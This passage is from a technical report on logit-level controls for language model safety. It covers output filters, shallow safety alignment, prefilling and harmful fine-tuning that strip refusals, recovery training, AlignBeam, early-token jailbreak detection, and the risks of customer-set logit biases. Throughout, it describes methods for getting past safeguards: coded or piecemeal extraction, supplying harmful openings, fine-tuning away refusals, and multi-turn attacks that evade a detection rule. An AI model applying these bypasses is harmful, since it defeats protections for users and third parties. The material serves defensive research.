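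Their first argument concerns programs, which models often write. By Rice's theorem, proved in 1953, no procedure can correctly decide for every possible program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. A filter therefore cannot always tell malicious programs from harmless ones. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem assumes unlimited memory, which real computers lack, but point out that detecting malware is hard in practice too. An operator can still reject every program that the filter cannot prove harmless, but this would also reject many harmless ones.

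The second argument applies to all text, including text of limited length. Suppose a user and a model agree on a reversible code for turning one message into another. If a message is forbidden, its coded version should be forbidden too, because the user can decode it. But a filter that checks only the output has no information about which code they are using, and any permitted message could stand for a forbidden one under some code. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that a consistent filter must either allow everything or block everything.

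The proof is valid, but it depends on strong assumptions, including that the model can apply any code the user describes. The code in the proof could be an arbitrary pairing of messages, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 there are about 10^47 possible texts of ten tokens. Most such pairings have no description short enough to fit in a prompt. In practice, users need codes with simple rules, and text in such a code often looks unusual enough for a filter to block. Glukhov and colleagues also note that models make mistakes when transforming text, though a model that can run programs would make fewer.

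The proof also assumes that any message that could be in code is in code. A cake recipe could stand for something forbidden, but almost no recipes do, so a filter that allows them will rarely be wrong. How much this low error rate helps depends on the harm. An operator who wants fewer insults can accept a few coded ones, but even one coded message might be too many if it contained instructions for a weapon.

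Finally, the filter in the proof sees only the finished output. Glukhov and colleagues say that their result does not cover filters that read both the prompt and the output, and that they did not consider methods that use the model's internal activations. Value-filtered decoding uses those activations and has access to the prompt, so the proof does not apply to it. It may still fail to recognize a code, especially one unlike anything in its training data.

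Most of these objections don't apply to a third argument, which is that a user can ask for harmless parts of something harmful in separate conversations and put them together afterwards. Each response is acceptable by itself, so even a filter that classified its meaning perfectly would allow it. However, the user has to know which parts to ask for and how they fit together. For example, a user who asks a model for single letters and already knows how to arrange them learns nothing new from it.

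In the most extreme version, the filter allows only two responses, and the user treats them as 0 and 1. The user could recover a forbidden text by asking for one binary digit at a time, without receiving any forbidden output. At eight digits per character, a text of 1,000 characters would take 8,000 requests if the model answered each one correctly. An operator would see nothing wrong in the individual responses, but would notice the thousands of strange questions if they monitored the account.

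Glukhov and colleagues accept that very strict syntactic rules can still be useful, especially when a model's output controls other software. PackMonitor's list of permitted package names is a good example. Because the list has some 700,000 names, each one could in theory carry about 19 bits of a secret message, but this doesn't make the tool any worse at keeping out invented packages. Glukhov and colleagues also recommend access controls, which do not depend on how a command is worded.

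## Whether early tokens decide what the model does next

Blocked content easily returns when the text has already led up to it, as when GPT-4o mini had written "via an" before the ban on "online" took effect. An earlier correction can change the direction of the text, and how much it does so depends on how strongly the opening words of an answer determine the rest.

### How one token affects the rest

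The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is a product with one factor for each token:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

A bias on the first token leaves the network as it was, but the network then calculates every later factor from a different text.

Suppose a model opens its answer to a dangerous request with a refusal with probability a. If a share h_R of the answers that open with a refusal turn out harmful, and a share h_C of the others do, the total share of harmful answers is

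a · h_R + (1 − a) · h_C.

Suppose a model opens 5 per cent of its answers with a refusal (a = 0.05), and that 2 per cent of those answers are harmful (h_R = 0.02), compared with 70 per cent of answers that open by complying (h_C = 0.70). Overall, 67 per cent of its answers are then harmful. Adding a bias of 4.3 to the logit of the word that opens refusals raises a to about 0.80 and lowers the share of harmful answers to 16 per cent. The bias applies only to the first token, and the unmodified model writes everything after it.

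If logit control were pure masking, the model would apologize and then comply as often as before. In the formula, h_R would equal h_C, and changing *a* would have no effect. Researchers can test this by choosing the opening themselves and letting the model continue.

### Refusal openings in models without safety training

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, tested two base models, which had no safety training, by starting each answer with the first words of a refusal. This technique is called prefilling. An operator could get the same result by forcing those tokens with large biases at the first few steps. GPT-4 judged the answers to 330 harmful requests from HEx-PHI, and the table gives the percentage it judged harmful.

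| Opening | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None supplied | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

This is strong evidence against pure masking. The weights were the same in every row, yet a few words reduced the share of harmful answers by at least 54 percentage points. Qi and colleagues attribute this to a pattern that models learn from ordinary writing, in which text that begins by declining a request rarely goes on to fulfil it. "I apologize" alone worked less well than the longer version, perhaps because an apology can precede many things other than a refusal.

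The models still tended to comply, since they gave harmful answers to most requests when nobody supplied an opening. That tendency rarely affected the text that followed a supplied refusal.

### Safety training that acts mainly on the opening

Safety training could achieve much of the same improvement just by making refusal openings more likely, and Qi and colleagues argue that current training largely does this. Llama 2 7B Chat, the safety-trained version of Llama 2, opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1 per cent of its answers to the harmful requests.

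Qi and colleagues measured how far into an answer safety training affects a model's predictions. They took harmful answers written by a jailbroken GPT-3.5 and, at each token, measured the KL divergence between the predictions of the model with and without safety training. The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later, so once a harmful answer was under way, the two models would have continued it in similar ways. The researchers call this shallow safety alignment.

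Training helps explain why a model that starts a harmful answer tends to continue it. People who write example answers do not normally give half a set of dangerous instructions and then refuse to continue. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, uses answers the model writes itself. Once the model nearly always begins its answers to harmful requests with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening from which it could learn to recover.

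In the most extreme case, training would reduce the probability of a harmful answer's first token to zero but leave the probability of the rest, given that token, at one. The model would never write the answer by itself, so it would pass any test that consisted only of requests, but anyone who supplied the first token would get the rest of the answer.

The result for Llama 2 Chat was less extreme. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, 42.1 per cent of the responses were harmful, and supplying 40 tokens raised this only to 57.0 per cent. The remaining responses were not harmful, which suggests that the training had some effect later in the answer, although some may have been harmless only because they were incoherent.

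Fine-tuning can also quickly remove a refusal opening. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. After six training steps, the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5 to 87.9 per cent, and the model's predictions changed most at the first few tokens.

### Training a model to recover

The researchers next trained Llama 2 Chat on 256 harmful requests. Half the time, the example answer began with up to 100 tokens of harmful content and then changed to a refusal. To preserve the model's usefulness, they mixed in ordinary requests paired with its original answers. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

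| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful tokens supplied | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| 40 harmful tokens supplied | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| GCG, on HEx-PHI | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Varied sampling settings, on HEx-PHI | 54.9 | 11.3 |

The extra training had little effect on general quality, with the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model falling from 51.8 to 49.5 per cent. The GCG attack still worked, but about half as often as before, and the model remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples.

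*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a later training method with the same aim, which suppressed unsafe tokens more strongly throughout the response. Its measure of suppression averaged 9.0 between tokens 20 and 100, compared with 3.3 after standard preference training.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model can still distinguish harmful from harmless text deep into a response. The method inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into a half-finished answer and examines the model's activations at that marker. Those activations separated harmful from harmless answers much more clearly than the activations at the last generated word, and the separation improved as the answer got longer. A harmful opening can therefore lead a model to continue an answer that its own activations mark as harmful.

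### Protecting refusals during fine-tuning

If the opening matters so much, a developer may be able to preserve safety during fine-tuning by protecting only a few tokens. Qi and colleagues tested this by limiting how much the model could learn at each position. Once a target token's probability had risen tenfold, their method cut the strength of further training on it to 2 per cent of normal at positions two to five, but only to 89 per cent at later positions.

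After fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples, Llama 2 Chat gave harmful answers 4.6 per cent of the time with this limit, compared with 88.9 per cent under ordinary fine-tuning. The limit also helped when the training data was harmless. Training the model to summarize conversations raised its rate of harmful answers to 23.4 per cent, and the limit reduced that to 3.2 per cent with little loss of summary quality. However, the limit slowed some learning, and accuracy on school arithmetic reached 37.4 per cent, compared with 41.7 per cent without it.

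Bach and Tran (2026), in *Guardrails in Logit Space*, protect particular words at every position. Their method, safety token regularization, adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

loss = usual loss + λ · average over positions of Σ (original logit − current logit)²,

where the sum covers a few tokens common in refusals, such as "I" and "cannot", and λ sets the strength. The model can learn the new task, but it pays a price for moving those logits.

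They too fine-tuned models on 100 very harmful examples and used an automatic classifier to count harmful responses. For Llama 2 Chat, ordinary fine-tuning raised the rate from 0 to 62.3 per cent, while protecting either "I" or "cannot" kept it at zero. For Llama 3, ordinary fine-tuning raised the rate from 12.7 to 47.3 per cent. The rate was 13.5 per cent with "I" protected, 7.7 per cent with "cannot" protected and 4.0 per cent with both protected.

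The penalty holds the logits of tokens such as "cannot" steady, but a token's probability also depends on the other logits. If fine-tuning raised the logits of all other tokens by 3, the penalty would be zero, yet the odds of "cannot" would fall by a factor of about 20. The low rates of harm suggest that this didn't happen in these experiments, but the penalty does not prevent it. Bach and Tran also set λ higher for riskier data, so a developer has to recognize the risk beforehand. They concede that constraints on tokens may not be enough for safety in general.

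### Borrowing the opening from another model

AlignBeam, a method by Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), uses a small safety-trained model to correct the first few tokens that a less safe model generates. SafeDecoding does something similar but needs two models with the same vocabulary. AlignBeam can combine models from different families, which is useful when a company has fine-tuned a model for medicine or finance and weakened its refusals.

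At each mixed step, the software takes the safe model's 50 most probable tokens, converts each to text and looks up that text in the main model's vocabulary. If the text corresponds to a single token v there, the token receives the score

α · p_safe(v) + (1 − α) · p_main(v).

If several of the safe model's tokens convert to the same token, the software adds their scores. By default, it drops any text that needs more than one token, which happens for about 12 per cent of the safe model's tokens when the models come from different families. It then rescales the scores to sum to one.

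Suppose the safe model gives "I" a probability of 0.70 and "Sure" 0.02, while the main model gives them 0.05 and 0.60. With α = 0.5, "I" scores 0.375 and "Sure" 0.31, so "I" ranks higher even though the main model alone would rank "Sure" far above it. The mixing also excludes any token outside the safe model's top 50, no matter how probable the main model makes it.

The software starts three candidate answers this way, extends each for a few mixed steps, and lets the main model finish them alone. A small language model then picks the safest answer.

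The depth test used the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and counted responses containing phrases typical of refusals. AdvBench is a set of 520 harmful requests, and the combined measure adds 167 from another set, HarmBench. The last column shows refusals of harmless requests designed to resemble harmful ones. All figures are percentages.

| Mixed steps | AdvBench | Combined harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
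| Unmodified model | 17.5 | 16.6 | 11.0 |
| 0 (candidate openings only) | 30.4 | 27.2 | 14.7 |
| 3 | 92.7 | 89.1 | 22.7 |
| 6 | 93.5 | 90.4 | 22.8 |
| 10 | 96.2 | 92.6 | 23.2 |
| 20 | 97.3 | 93.0 | 32.4 |

Mixing three steps produces most of the increase. Extending the mixing from three to 20 steps added only 3.9 points on the combined measure, 2.6 of them after the sixth step. But over-refusal also rose, from 22.7 to 32.4 per cent.

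The test is weaker evidence for feedback from early tokens than Qi and colleagues' prefilling experiment, because the mixing acts on the phrases that the researchers counted. The software also limits how much the main model can add when a candidate opens with a standard refusal. The maximum is 20 tokens plus the number of mixed steps, so after three mixed steps the model can add at most 23 tokens, which leaves little room to return to the harmful request. Chawla and colleagues imposed this limit because base models tend to invent content after a refusal.

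With six mixed steps and α = 0.5, the share of AdvBench responses that a separate classifier labelled safe based on their content also rose, from 52.5 to 98.3 per cent. The 52.5 per cent figure is so high partly because the base model often wrote incoherent text, which the classifier correctly labelled harmless.

Starting with a refusal did not always prevent a harmful answer. After six mixed steps, DeepSeek-Math, a model trained for mathematics, would refuse and then give the harmful answer anyway. Chawla and colleagues used 20 steps for this model, which made the problem less common but did not eliminate it. They suggest that the model's training included no examples of what should follow a refusal. The gap between h_C and h_R can therefore be much smaller in one model than in another.

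AlignBeam also did little against prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of longer attacks. Refusals by Llama 3.1 8B rose only from 13.3 to 19.7 per cent, and the researchers attribute the small increase to harmful content that appears after the mixed tokens. Applying the method to the safety-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B lowered the share of responses judged correct on these prompts from 62.2 to 52.0 per cent, so taking an opening from a smaller model can prevent a better response from the main one.

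### What the first five tokens reveal

Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, examined whether the first few logits already indicate how a jailbreak will end. Their method, Temporal Logit Observability, changes nothing in the output. At each step t, it calculates

S_t = average logit of compliance words − average logit of refusal words,

using the ten highest logits from a list of each kind. A positive value means that words such as "Sure" and "Step" outscore words such as "Sorry" and "cannot".

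The researchers ran three kinds of attack on four models, with 60 harmful requests for each combination. Within the first five tokens, the average S_t for successful attacks was more than one standard deviation above the average for failed ones. A randomly chosen successful attack would have a higher five-token average than a randomly chosen failed one 77 per cent of the time.

This overall figure overstates how reliable the signal was for individual combinations. The average within combinations was 72 per cent, and for GCG attacks on Qwen it was 55 per cent, barely better than chance. Before the model had written anything, the value of S already ranked 68 per cent of pairs correctly. Some of the difference therefore comes from the prompt, so the early tokens may partly reveal an outcome that was already likely.

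Park and colleagues also compared S_t with activations halfway through each network, along a direction that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. In Llama, the two signals were strongly correlated, and the logit signal usually moved one step earlier. Feedback could explain this, because the logits at each step determine the network's next input token. But the researchers did not change the logits to see whether the activations would follow, and the prompt could have caused both movements. The correlation was weaker in Mistral and Gemma, and in Qwen it had the opposite sign under two of the three attacks.

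They then tried a simple rule that replaces the answer with a refusal if S_t has not fallen below zero within five tokens. The rule reduced the attacks' overall success rate from 39.6 to 13.1 per cent. It blocked no plain harmless requests, but it blocked 46.0 per cent of harmless requests written in the same format as the attacks. A version that also used the signal before the first token blocked 12.6 per cent of these formatted harmless requests.

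The rule stopped none of the 41 successful multi-turn attacks across the four models. Since the rule let them through, refusal words must have scored higher than compliance words at least once in the first five tokens of each answer, yet the answers still became harmful. A brief rise in the logits of refusal words is evidently much weaker protection than a written refusal.

### Steering a token inside the model

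*Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* (Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada, 2025) gives a mathematical argument that controlling a single token could be enough to prevent toxic output. Its "first token" is an extra one placed before the prompt, and a controller would steer that token's activations as they pass through the network. The method is closer to activation steering than to logit control, but it also relies on the fact that one token can influence how the model processes others.

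They treat progress through the network's layers as continuous time. Let h be a toxicity limit minus the toxicity that a classifier predicts from the last token's activations. The output is acceptable as long as h is not negative. A controller can ensure this by keeping

dh/dt ≥ −k · h

for some positive constant k, which forces h to fall more slowly as it approaches zero. If h starts at h₀, it can never be less than h₀ · exp(−kt), so it stays positive.

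The controller can affect h only indirectly. It sets how the first token's activations change, and those activations affect how the last token's activations change through attention, the mechanism by which tokens influence one another. The proof therefore applies a similar condition to dh/dt + k · h, which the controller can influence directly. It also requires that, whenever the last token is at or beyond the edge of the safe region, moving its activations in some direction changes the classifier's score. Otherwise, the controller could not use the score to find a safer direction.

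Silvestre and colleagues assume idealized conditions: a smooth classifier, a starting point inside the safe region and a controller that can push the first token as hard as necessary. A real network has a limited number of separate layers, and a classifier can misjudge toxicity. The proof also requires the first token to have enough influence at every state the network might reach. They argue that this holds for almost all weights at any one state, but that does not establish it for all states at once. They did not build a controller or run an experiment.

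### Redirecting a response without relying on its opening

An early correction takes little computation and can affect hundreds of later tokens. It helps most when the gap between h_C and h_R is large, but a model with a large gap is also the least safe if a harmful opening gets through. In Llama 2 Chat, supplying ten tokens of a harmful answer raised the rate of harmful responses to 51.5 per cent. After Qi and colleagues' recovery training, the same ten tokens produced harmful responses only 2.9 per cent of the time. Controlling the opening would therefore make a large difference to the original model and very little to the retrained one.

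A developer who can retrain the model has good reason to do so. An operator who cannot may still prevent many harmful answers by correcting the opening of the answer, but should also test how the model continues after a bad opening. Counting refusals of ordinary requests would not reveal a failure to recover from one.

A fixed rule also has the best chance of performing as well as a context-dependent one at the start of an answer. Chawla and colleagues started every answer from Llama 3.1 8B with "I cannot comply with that request because". The refusal rate on AdvBench was 97.7 per cent, slightly above AlignBeam's 94.4. But a fixed rule would also start the answer to a question about baking with a refusal, so the difficulty is deciding when to use such an opening.

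## Who can set the bias and whom it protects against

Whoever controls the software that picks the tokens decides when an answer opens with a refusal and which words the model cannot write. For a chatbot, this is usually the operator, the company that offers the product. Some services also let customers set biases, and anyone who downloads a model's weights can choose all the decoding rules. A ban that protects children using a homework app may do little to stop a user who tries to get around it, and it does nothing to stop someone who controls the software and can remove the ban.

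### Which services offer logit bias

As of October 2026, OpenAI's reference page for its chat interface, *Create chat completion*, still describes a logit bias setting with a range of −100 to 100. But support for settings varies between models, particularly the newer reasoning models. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models, listed logit bias as unsupported with reasoning models in July 2025 and kept it on the list after GPT-5 came out. An unofficial 2026 reference, *OpenAI chat completions*, reports that GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 return an error if a request includes the setting. GPT-6 Astra is available through the same interface, but it is unclear whether it accepts biases.

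Developers can therefore rely on the setting mainly with older models such as GPT-4o. OpenAI plans to shut down several of these (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo) on 23 October 2026.

Anthropic accepts requests in OpenAI's format so that developers can try its Claude models without rewriting their programs. *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, the Chinese version of Anthropic's guide to this service, lists logit bias as ignored. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the service ignores most unsupported settings without returning an error. If an operator switched an app that relies on logit-bias bans from GPT-4o to Claude this way, the app would run normally without the bans, and only a test for the banned words would reveal the problem.

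It is unclear whether Google offers the setting for its current Gemini models.

Open serving software usually gives more control. vLLM accepts biases from −100 to 100 with each request and limits values outside that range to the nearest endpoint. It also accepts a list of permitted tokens and blocks all others. The *README.md* for the server in llama.cpp, a program for running open models, gives no range for the bias, but setting it to "false" ensures that a token never appears. The server accepts words and phrases as well as token numbers, but it applies the bias to each token separately, so banning a two-word insult could block both words everywhere. Some open software lacks the setting. For example, OpenVINO's *OpenAI API completions endpoint* lists it as unsupported.

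### Protecting ordinary users from accidents

Logit control works best when the operator sets the biases and users are not trying to get around them. Suppose an app produces a million responses a day and 1,000 of them contain abuse. A control that prevents 80 per cent of these leaves 200, but few users will see one because nobody is searching for the prompts that produce them.

Such an operator can rely on a fixed ban to keep the listed tokens out of the output. OpenAI's *Using logit bias to define token probability* makes the slightly weaker claim that a bias of −100 blocks a token "in most cases". By the odds rule, a token would need odds of about 10^43 to 1 before the bias to have an even chance of being chosen after it, so the ban is far more likely to fail because the model writes the word with other tokens.

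Serving software can also leave gaps in a ban. When an operator gives vLLM a forbidden word, vLLM tokenizes the word with and without a leading space, but it bans the version with the space only if both versions have the same number of tokens. If a slur takes two tokens at the start of a text but only one after a space, the ban misses the form that the model would normally use mid-sentence. The operator would have to ban that token separately by its ID.

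A context-dependent method can reduce kinds of harm that no list covers, but it cannot guarantee that any particular response will be safe. In value-filtered decoding, the calibrated limit on unnecessary interventions is likely to hold for ordinary traffic until the operator adds a new subject or attracts different users.

The operator also needs enough access to use such a method. In Hugging Face's examples, whoever runs the model writes a context-dependent control as code and passes it to the function that generates text. OpenAI's interface accepts only one list of biases for the whole response. It also returns the probabilities of at most 20 candidate tokens per step, whereas Liu and colleagues used 100 to correct Ada. A customer who wants a context-dependent control will usually have to run an open model or persuade the provider to build the control.

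### Facing a determined user

A determined user can try many prompts and needs only one to work. If a control lets 1 per cent of attempts through and each attempt is independent, 100 attempts have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. Reducing the rate to 0.1 per cent still leaves the same chance over 1,000 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, so a control may block the same request every time, while a user who learns from failures may succeed sooner than the calculation suggests.

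A fixed ban still keeps the exact banned strings, such as the name of a tool that an agent must not call, out of the output. The ban is much less useful if the user can get the same information in a paraphrase, another language or a simple code.

A context-dependent method can recognize some paraphrases, but its accuracy on ordinary prompts does not reliably predict its accuracy on prompts written to defeat it. AlignBeam, for example, was far less effective against the longer attacks in WildJailbreak than against plain harmful requests. Calibrating a value filter does not help either, because it does not limit missed harms.

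Limiting the number of attempts can therefore matter as much as improving the control. If the operator closed an account after 20 failed attempts, a user with a 1 per cent chance of success per attempt would have only about an 18 per cent chance of succeeding before losing the account. This protection is weaker if the user can easily open another account.

### When the user sets the biases

Some users set biases to protect themselves. The AI Dungeon players who banned "suddenly" were choosing what they wanted to read, and a recovering alcoholic might ban the names of drinks for a similar reason. A fixed ban works well for them because they decide what counts as unwanted and have no reason to get around it.

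The interests of the user and the provider may also conflict, and IOActive warns that people could use the same control to weaken a model's refusals.

A provider that accepts biases from customers can still enforce its own bans by setting a banned token's logit to minus infinity, because adding any finite number leaves it there. If the provider instead uses a large finite penalty, a large enough customer bias could cancel it.

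Value-filtered decoding also removes tokens completely, so with a perfect value function it would still prevent unsafe endings when customers set finite biases. A real estimator is less dependable. Einbinder and colleagues trained theirs on responses generated without such biases, so it may make more mistakes on text the model would rarely generate without them. The provider would need to retest it with the biases customers use. Methods that only shift probabilities, such as DExperts, offer less assurance because they leave unwanted tokens some chance of being chosen.

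### When somebody runs the weights

A person who runs the weights on their own computer decides which controls to apply, if any, so neither a fixed ban nor a context-dependent method can guarantee protection against them. In vLLM, for example, the bias and the list of banned words are optional settings that are off unless a request includes them.

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot rely on decoding rules to prevent deliberate misuse. Storing a fixed bias in the last layer would not help much, since anyone with the weights can change it too. Safety training takes more effort to undo, but Qi and colleagues' fine-tuning of Llama 2 Chat suggests the extra effort can be small.

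Decoding rules can still protect other people who use the same copy of the model. Suppose a hospital runs an open model for its nurses. The administrators can remove any rule, but the nurses can only type prompts. A ban on the name of a discontinued drug would protect the nurses from an accidental recommendation, as long as the administrators keep the ban in place.

### IOActive's proposed countermeasures

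IOActive recommends many safeguards for services that accept logit biases, but it tested none of them. Some have outside support, while others are only proposals.

Limits on permitted biases have the clearest support because their immediate effect follows from the softmax arithmetic. The usual range of −100 to 100 is too wide to serve as a safety limit, since it lets a customer ban or force a token with near certainty. Under a limit of ±1, a customer could raise a token's odds by a factor of at most 7.4, by adding 1 to its logit and subtracting 1 from all the others. This would raise a probability of 0.001 to about 0.007.

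Even this tight limit allows a large effect over a long response. If the word kept the same probability at each step, its chance of appearing at least once in 300 tokens would rise from 26 to 89 per cent. The limit would also prevent customers from setting protective bans.

Ignoring the logit biases that customers set, as Anthropic does, prevents any misuse of the setting but also removes its benefits. Providers may restrict it for reasons other than safety. Microsoft lists temperature and top-p sampling, along with logit bias, as unsupported for reasoning models, which suggests a broader decision to fix how those models choose tokens.

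IOActive also proposes a blacklist that the provider updates as new threats appear. The blacklist could stop customers from biasing particular tokens, but harmless words can still contribute to harmful text. IOActive recognizes part of this problem and recommends tools to analyse how biases interact, because several together may have effects that none has alone. It does not describe how these tools would work.

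Monitoring the biases that customers send is easier than judging the intent behind a prompt, because each request specifies which tokens to change and by how much. However, IOActive gives no evidence that monitoring can distinguish hostile patterns from legitimate ones. Hostile requests may also be so rare that most alarms are false. Suppose one request in 10,000 is hostile, and a detector flags 90 per cent of hostile requests and 1 per cent of the rest. In a million requests, it would flag 90 hostile ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

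Looking at many requests from the same user could help. OpenAI lets developers attach a stable identifier to each user's requests so that the company can detect people who repeatedly break its rules. A provider could combine such an identifier with a record of the biases sent, but it would need to measure how much this helps.

The other recommendations include clear criteria for legitimate uses, several stages of approval for significant changes, user education, and periodic audits. These may be sensible, but none has comparable evidence behind it. IOActive also recommends a quick way to reverse harmful biases. A provider can remove a bias before the next request, but users may already have read text that it affected.

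### Adding a classifier for finished text

A classifier run on the finished response can catch harm that a word list misses, such as an insult made of ordinary words or an apology followed by dangerous instructions. It works regardless of who set the biases, as long as the provider runs it where customers cannot switch it off. OpenAI's chat interface offers an optional check of this kind, with one mode that scores a response and another that blocks it.

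Output classifiers are better supported by evidence than monitoring is, but that evidence includes Perspective's errors on model-written text. It also does not show how well a current classifier would perform on the output of a deliberately biased model.

A classifier adds less to logit control when both tend to miss the same harmful responses. Suppose logit control reduces the share of harmful responses from 5 to 1 per cent, and a classifier catches 80 per cent of harmful responses in output produced without logit control. If it also catches 80 per cent of those that remain under logit control, the harmful responses that get through are 0.2 per cent of all responses. But logit control may have removed the most obvious cases, leaving text that is harder to classify. If the classifier catches only half of the remaining harmful responses, that share is 0.5 per cent.

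In the worst case, the classifier adds nothing. This could happen if an operator trained both a value estimator and a classifier on labels from a judge that always misses one kind of fraud. IOActive's advice to use several classifiers with different methods is therefore reasonable, though the classifiers would help only if their errors differed.

A word ban could make a classifier's task harder. Look-alike Cyrillic letters sometimes appeared in output under the stepwise ban that Melcer and colleagues tested, and a classifier trained on ordinary spelling might miss an insult written with them. An operator should therefore test the classifier on output generated with the bans in place.

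Logit control can reduce the number of responses that a classifier rejects. If 90 per cent of a model's responses to some prompt are harmful, the model would have to generate an average of ten responses before a perfect classifier accepted one. If logit control lowered the harmful share to 20 per cent, the average would fall to 1.25.

The classifier works best if it finishes before the user sees any of the response. But many chatbots stream their responses, showing the text as the model writes it. LiteLLM, software that connects applications to many model providers, lets its safety checks block a streamed response but not rewrite it. By the time a check has enough text to recognize the harm, the user may have already read the harmful part. Waiting for the full response avoids this but makes the chatbot feel slower.

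For an agent, the check has to finish before the command runs, because a classifier that flags a deletion afterward can alert the operator but cannot restore the files.
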